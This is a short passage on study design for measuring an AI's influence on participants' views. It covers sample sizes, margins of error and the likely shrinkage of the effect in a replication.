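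Researchers could recruit half of each group in a second country. With 855 people per group in each country, the estimated difference in the AI's influence between the countries would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the study could detect a large difference but might miss a moderate one. Researchers could also have a second model write half of the texts and compare the two models' influence with similar precision.

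A separate team should also repeat the study with new participants. According to the guidelines, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. The AI's 15-point influence would then shrink to 7 points or less, and a replication with only 175 people per group would probably fail to detect it.
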